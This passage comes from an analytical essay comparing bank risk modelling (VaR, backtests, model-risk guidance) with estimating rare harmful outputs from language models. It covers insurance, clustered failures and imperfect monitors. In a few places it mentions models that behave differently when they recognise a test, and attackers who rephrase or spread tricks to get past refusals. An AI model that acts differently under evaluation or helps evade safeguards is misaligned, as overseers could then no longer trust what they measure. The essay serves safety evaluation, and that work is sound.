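In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that past claims won't solve the pricing problem, because AI changes too fast for old losses to predict new ones. They propose using performance test scores in place of claims data, and working with model providers to track how much each customer uses AI. Of these approaches, this one most closely matches the chain from output to loss, with test scores standing in for the output probability and usage for the number of queries. But it's only a proposal, and the lead author works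 for a company that specialises in AI insurance.

Many customers could also suffer losses at once. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The expected total is $10 million, and if the losses are independent, the chance of paying more than $20 million is only about 0.15%. But if 800 of the firms rely on three providers, one of those providers must serve at least 267 firms. A defect that caused losses for all its customers would cost the insurer at least $267 million. Neither the expected loss per firm nor an output probability measured one query at a time shows this risk.

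Researchers model wider events when they study shared failures. CyberCube (2026), which sells risk models to insurers, has published six families of AI events to help them identify where losses could arise. Such a list is a starting point for scenarios, but it doesn't supply their probabilities.

### Comparing safeguards

SaferAI cites nuclear power to argue for modelling despite this uncertainty. In 1975, American regulators published the first large study of the probability of reactor accidents, and in 1979 they partly rejected its findings. Yet the study had identified seemingly minor events as major contributors to the risk, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 developed from such events. The precedent is encouraging, though a reactor's possible failures are much easier to list than a language model's.

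A loss model can help rank safeguards even if its estimate of total loss is badly wrong. Suppose one safeguard cuts the output probability to a tenth, and another cuts the chance of harm from each output to a third. The first leaves less than a third as much expected harm as the second, whether the expected loss was originally $68,000 or $197 million. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that the same measure can come out best in two models with very different totals. They think many current models give lower bounds because the models cover only some scenarios, which makes them better suited to comparing measures than to certifying that a system is safe.

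Splitting a risk into factors can also show where a defence would help most. None of the four main factors drove the increase in risk in all nine of SaferAI's scenarios. In the small-firm scenario, the human experts' estimates implied that attackers without AI would fail more often at gaining higher access rights than at moving between machines, while attackers using the AI of late 2025 would fail more often at moving between machines. A defender could test this prediction in a practice attack without knowing the yearly damage.

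Rankings can still be wrong if a safeguard changes people's behaviour. Suppose it lowers the chance of a harmful reply to a request from 10% to 1%. Among people who ask once, it prevents 90% of the harmful replies, but an attacker who is willing to ask 500 times still has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one. A loss model that holds the number of queries fixed would estimate a 90% reduction in both cases.

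## Which lessons from banking apply to language models

Attackers who keep asking after a refusal are changing their behaviour in response to a safeguard, as traders did with risk limits. Banks learned that this can make a risk estimate unreliable. But testers of a language model can also do things that banks could not. Most importantly, they can repeat an event as often as they like.

| | Banks | Language models | Easier to estimate for |
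|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | One history of markets and losses | Testers can rerun one query millions of times | Language models |
| Observations a year | About 250 trading days | Hundreds of billions of queries | Language models |
| Stability | Markets and positions change daily | A version stays fixed, but its users, tools and system prompts change | Language models, slightly |
| Seeing the failure | Most losses reach the accounts | A grader must spot the output, and later harm often stays hidden | Banks |
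| Reaction to controls | Traders adapt | Attackers adapt | Neither |
| Shared failures | Banks hold different positions, though they may sell together | One model answers everyone | Banks |
| Effect of testing | Prices don't depend on whether an analyst is running a test | Some models act differently when they recognize a test | Banks |

### Reruns and drift

Banks have little data on rare losses because they can observe only one history. *The Emperor has no Clothes* (Daníelsson, 2000) gives the example of the 99% ten-day VaR that regulators required. A year of 250 trading days contains only 25 separate ten-day periods, too few to estimate a loss that should occur in one period out of 100. Daníelsson thinks a bank would need at least 3,000 days of data, or about 12 years, to estimate it directly. A tester can draw 3,000 replies to one query in an afternoon, all from the same language model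 under the same conditions, and draw more if the answer is still unclear.

One-day forecasts for a single asset are an easier case. Daníelsson compared several models on such forecasts during the 1990s, dividing the number of exceptions (losses worse than the forecast) by the number each model implied, so that a perfect model scores 1. At the 99% level, a GARCH model with normally distributed returns scored anywhere from 0.37 to 2.18. Extreme value theory did best at the 99.9% level, but the GARCH model generally did better at 95%. Forecasts for language models have the advantage of abundant queries, and OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour had a median error of a factor of 1.5 for behaviours much rarer than one in 100.

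However, reruns only account for chance in the model's replies. As with market prices, we observe only one history of queries. Williams and colleagues found that a model's rates of misbehaviour changed within a release, even though its parameters can stay the same throughout. For the median behaviour, the rate varied more within a release than between releases, although for the most variable behaviours the new release mattered more. OpenAI also changed system prompts during these periods, so the variation can't all be attributed to users.

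The team sampled conversations from a long period but now suspects that the most recent ones would have worked better. Daníelsson found that in markets, longer records forecast at least as well as recent data and gave steadier results. A plausible reason for the difference is that markets return to old conditions, while people seldom return to old ways of using a chatbot.

When a system prompt changes, the developer can rerun the old queries with the new prompt. A bank can apply old price changes to a new portfolio, but it can't find out how other traders would have reacted to its trades.

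### Risk that responds to its own measurement

Daníelsson's case against risk models centres on that reaction. Most risk models treat markets like the weather, which a forecast doesn't change. They assume that traders are so numerous and varied that their actions amount to random noise, but in a crisis traders start to act alike.

In 1987, many institutions used *portfolio insurance*, a strategy of trading futures to limit their losses when share prices fell. It worked in calm markets. During that year's crash, they all tried to make the same trades, and the futures markets stopped working properly. In the Russian crisis of 1998, the volatility of some assets more than doubled, which pushed many banks over their risk limits at once. Those banks sold the same assets, so prices swung further and buyers became harder to find.

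Daníelsson concludes that "a risk model breaks down when used for its intended purpose." The two crises support the mechanism better than they support such a general rule. He grants that banks with similar incentives might have sold together without any regulation, as they did in 1987.

Suppose a developer releases a model only if its estimated rate of some catastrophic output is below one in 10 million. In banking, people change their behavior in response to risk estimates, but this hardly applies to accidents with a language model. People with innocent questions don't know the estimate and wouldn't ask anything different if they did, so the tester's position is much like that of a weather forecaster, whose forecast doesn't change the weather.

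The developer does know the estimate, so even if everyone is honest, it may select a version that passed by luck. Suppose it trains ten versions, each with a true rate of 3 in 10 million, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of a factor of three. Each version has a 16% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passes is 82%. The developer will release a version that passes, but a fresh estimate of that version, with new queries and independent errors, would pass only 16% of the time. Training a model directly against the estimate is riskier still, as ARC warns.

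Attackers who adapt cause a larger error. Jones and colleagues assume in their misuse forecasts that attackers don't adapt, so test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Suppose that at release, one query in 10 million uses a trick that works half the time. The trick adds only 5 in 100 million to the failure rate, and the model passes a threshold of 1 in 10 million. If the trick later spreads to one query in 10,000, it adds 5 in 100,000, which is 500 times the threshold, even though the estimate was correct at release.

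Attackers respond to the safeguard whether or not anyone has estimated a probability, so their behavior differs somewhat from Daníelsson's loop. In 1998, the risk limits themselves prompted the selling. The developer's response to a good result is a closer parallel. A model that passes may get more users, more tools and fewer restrictions, much as low VaR encouraged banks to buy more before 2007. Each of those changes alters the query distribution that the estimate covered.

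A bank or AI developer can also meet a risk threshold without reducing the most severe harms. VaR is one point on the distribution of losses, so a bank can lower its reported VaR by buying protection against losses around that point and paying for it by accepting larger losses further out. A limit on the rate of harmful outputs has a similar weakness because it ignores severity. A safeguard that blocks the nine crudest of every ten weapon recipes cuts the rate by 90%, but the remaining recipe may account for most of the danger.

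Nobody yet knows how accurate OpenAI's forecasts would remain if they were used this way, because the GPT-5.4 forecasts the company checked came too late to affect the release.

Daníelsson (2008), in *Blame the Models*, considers risk models useful for frequent small events, such as those a bank manages internally, but not for events that threaten the whole financial system. This division is harder to apply to language models because they answer so many queries. At a billion queries a day, an output with a probability of one in a million per query would occur about a thousand times a day.

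### What a backtest can settle

A developer with that much traffic can check a claimed rate of one in a billion within days, if it detects the failures. If the claim is right, the developer should see one failure a day on average, and the chance of four or more on a given day is about 2%. If the real rate is ten times as high, the average is ten a day and the chance of three or fewer is about 1%. One day is enough to distinguish the two rates fairly well, and within a week even a threefold error would usually show. These figures assume that failures are independent.

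By the rule of three, supporting a claim of one catastrophe in 1,000 years with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

Both claims can be true of the same model. At a billion queries a day, a rate of one in a billion produces 365 dangerous outputs a year. If one in 365,000 of those outputs leads to a catastrophe, there will be one catastrophe every 1,000 years on average. The backtest can confirm the rate of dangerous outputs in a few days, but it provides almost no information about how often those outputs lead to a catastrophe.

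Bank regulation had the same gap, because exceptions at the 99% level are very weak evidence about the chance that a bank will collapse. Daníelsson suggests that regulators may have picked that level because more extreme ones were too hard to model. AI developers could easily do the same by checking the rates they can measure and treating the result as evidence about catastrophes.

Imperfect detection weakens even the estimate of how often a model produces catastrophic outputs. If a monitor catches only one failure in ten, three days without an alarm support a rate below one in 100 million, rather than the one in a billion that perfect detection would support. Someone who asked for weapon instructions and got them won't report the failure. Graders also make mistakes, which can push the estimate up or down.

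*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7), issued in 2011 by two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, covers forecasts that take too long to check. It tells banks to add early-warning measures and evaluations over shorter periods, but not to treat these as substitutes for a backtest. For a language model, an early warning might be a rise in replies that give part of a dangerous procedure. Such a rise could show that the estimated probability of a catastrophic output is too low, but the estimate could be wrong even without one.

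A backtest on real traffic helps detect a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test, because the rate of harmful outputs in use will exceed the forecast. It won't help if the model misbehaves only when it has an opportunity that ordinary traffic almost never provides. For example, three billion harmless chat replies don't bound the probability that the model would cause harm if it controlled a company's payment system.

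### A thousand failures at once

Backtests also become much weaker when failures cluster. Suppose two models each answer a billion queries a day and produce an average of 1,000 dangerous outputs a year. The first model's failures are independent, while the second's come in single-day bursts of 1,000 that occur at random, once a year on average.

| | Independent failures | Bursts of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
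| Average number a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Typical worst day, in a year with failures | 8 or 9 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a year with none | Practically zero | 37% |
| Chance of 2,000 or more in a year | Practically zero | 26% |
| Chance of a month with none | Practically zero | 92% |

A response team that can contain 20 failures a day would contain every independent failure but only 2% of the failures in a burst. Yet the chance of at least one failure in a year is almost 100% for the model with independent failures and 63% for the model with bursts, so the model with bursts looks safer by this measure of aggregate risk.

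A model that fails in bursts will probably look safer in a backtest than it is. After a month of 30 billion queries without a failure, a tester who assumed independence would put the failure rate below one in 10 billion. The true average rate is 27 times that bound, because the bursts come only about once a year and the test covers a single month.

Bursts are plausible because all users share one model. A user who finds a trick that works can post it online, and thousands of people can try it the same day. A faulty update to a system prompt could also cause a burst, without any attacker. The formula for aggregate risk correctly multiplies probabilities for any given set of queries, because the model samples each reply separately. The difficulty is forecasting which queries will arrive. Jones and colleagues draw each elicitation probability at random from the fitted distribution, which leaves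 out days when thousands of dangerous queries arrive together.

This dependence may be hard to see in ordinary times. Daníelsson cites monthly figures for the American and German markets, whose correlation was 0.35 overall, 0.09 when both were rising and 0.52 when both were falling. A model's failures that look independent in normal weeks could still come in a burst. Counting the separate causes of failures, as well as the failures themselves, would give a developer a better idea of how much independent evidence it has.

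One large benefit of the concentration is that the developer can fix the fault for everyone at once, whereas no bank could stop the fall in American house prices. A trick that would cause 1,000 failures spread evenly over a day causes about 42 if the developer blocks it after an hour.

### How bank supervisors govern model error

Under SR 11-7, a bank has to manage the risk that a model contains errors, or that people use a sound model for something it doesn't suit, as it manages the risk of bad loans. UBS misused a model when it relied on a one-day VaR for securities that would take far longer to sell. A developer would make the same mistake by applying a failure rate from short chats to an agent that works for hours.

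The main safeguard is *effective challenge*, which is criticism from informed people who have no stake in the result and enough influence to get the model changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC observe that a model's users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A team waiting to release a product has little reason to question a low estimate of its danger, so someone outside the team should question it.

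Several of the 2011 recommendations fit tail estimates closely. They tell banks to report a range where a single figure would suggest false precision. When banks backtest VaR, they should check whether exceptions cluster as well as count them. If data are too scarce to validate a model, the bank should tell the people who rely on it and compensate for the uncertainty with other controls. This last recommendation usually applies to estimates of one-in-a-billion catastrophes, because data on them are usually scarce.

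The guidance also warns that an extreme point on a modelled distribution isn't necessarily cautious, because the distribution itself may be wrong. A developer that used the 99.9th percentile of a fitted tail could still greatly underestimate the risk if the test queries left out a way of eliciting catastrophic outputs.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7. It keeps effective challenge and backtesting, and banks should still consider errors that could affect several models at once through shared data or assumptions. It is looser in other ways, such as letting the timing of model reviews vary instead of calling for a review of each model at least once a year. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticize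 a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

The revised guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. A Gumbel-tail forecast of a chatbot's failures still seems to meet the guidance's definition of a model, since it uses statistical theory to turn data into an estimate, even though the chatbot itself is excluded. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the revision, says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI.

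On November 4, the OCC issued a separate framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of "Super Intelligence", its new name for artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying each use by the consequences of failure, how freely the system can act and how closely people oversee it. By that standard, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach gives more weight to what a failure would do than to how often it would happen, which makes sense when nobody can estimate the frequency well.

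Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that monitoring under the framework may cover both average performance and infrequent events that could cause serious harm. The framework sets no enforceable requirements, and it concerns the banks that use AI, not the companies that develop it.

OpenAI has published figures on model misbehaviour, but they aren't necessarily safety limits. For example, the limit of about 1 in 35,000 conversations from its GPT-5.4 audit is the rate at which Williams and colleagues expected to detect a new kind of misalignment, not a rate they considered acceptable for release.
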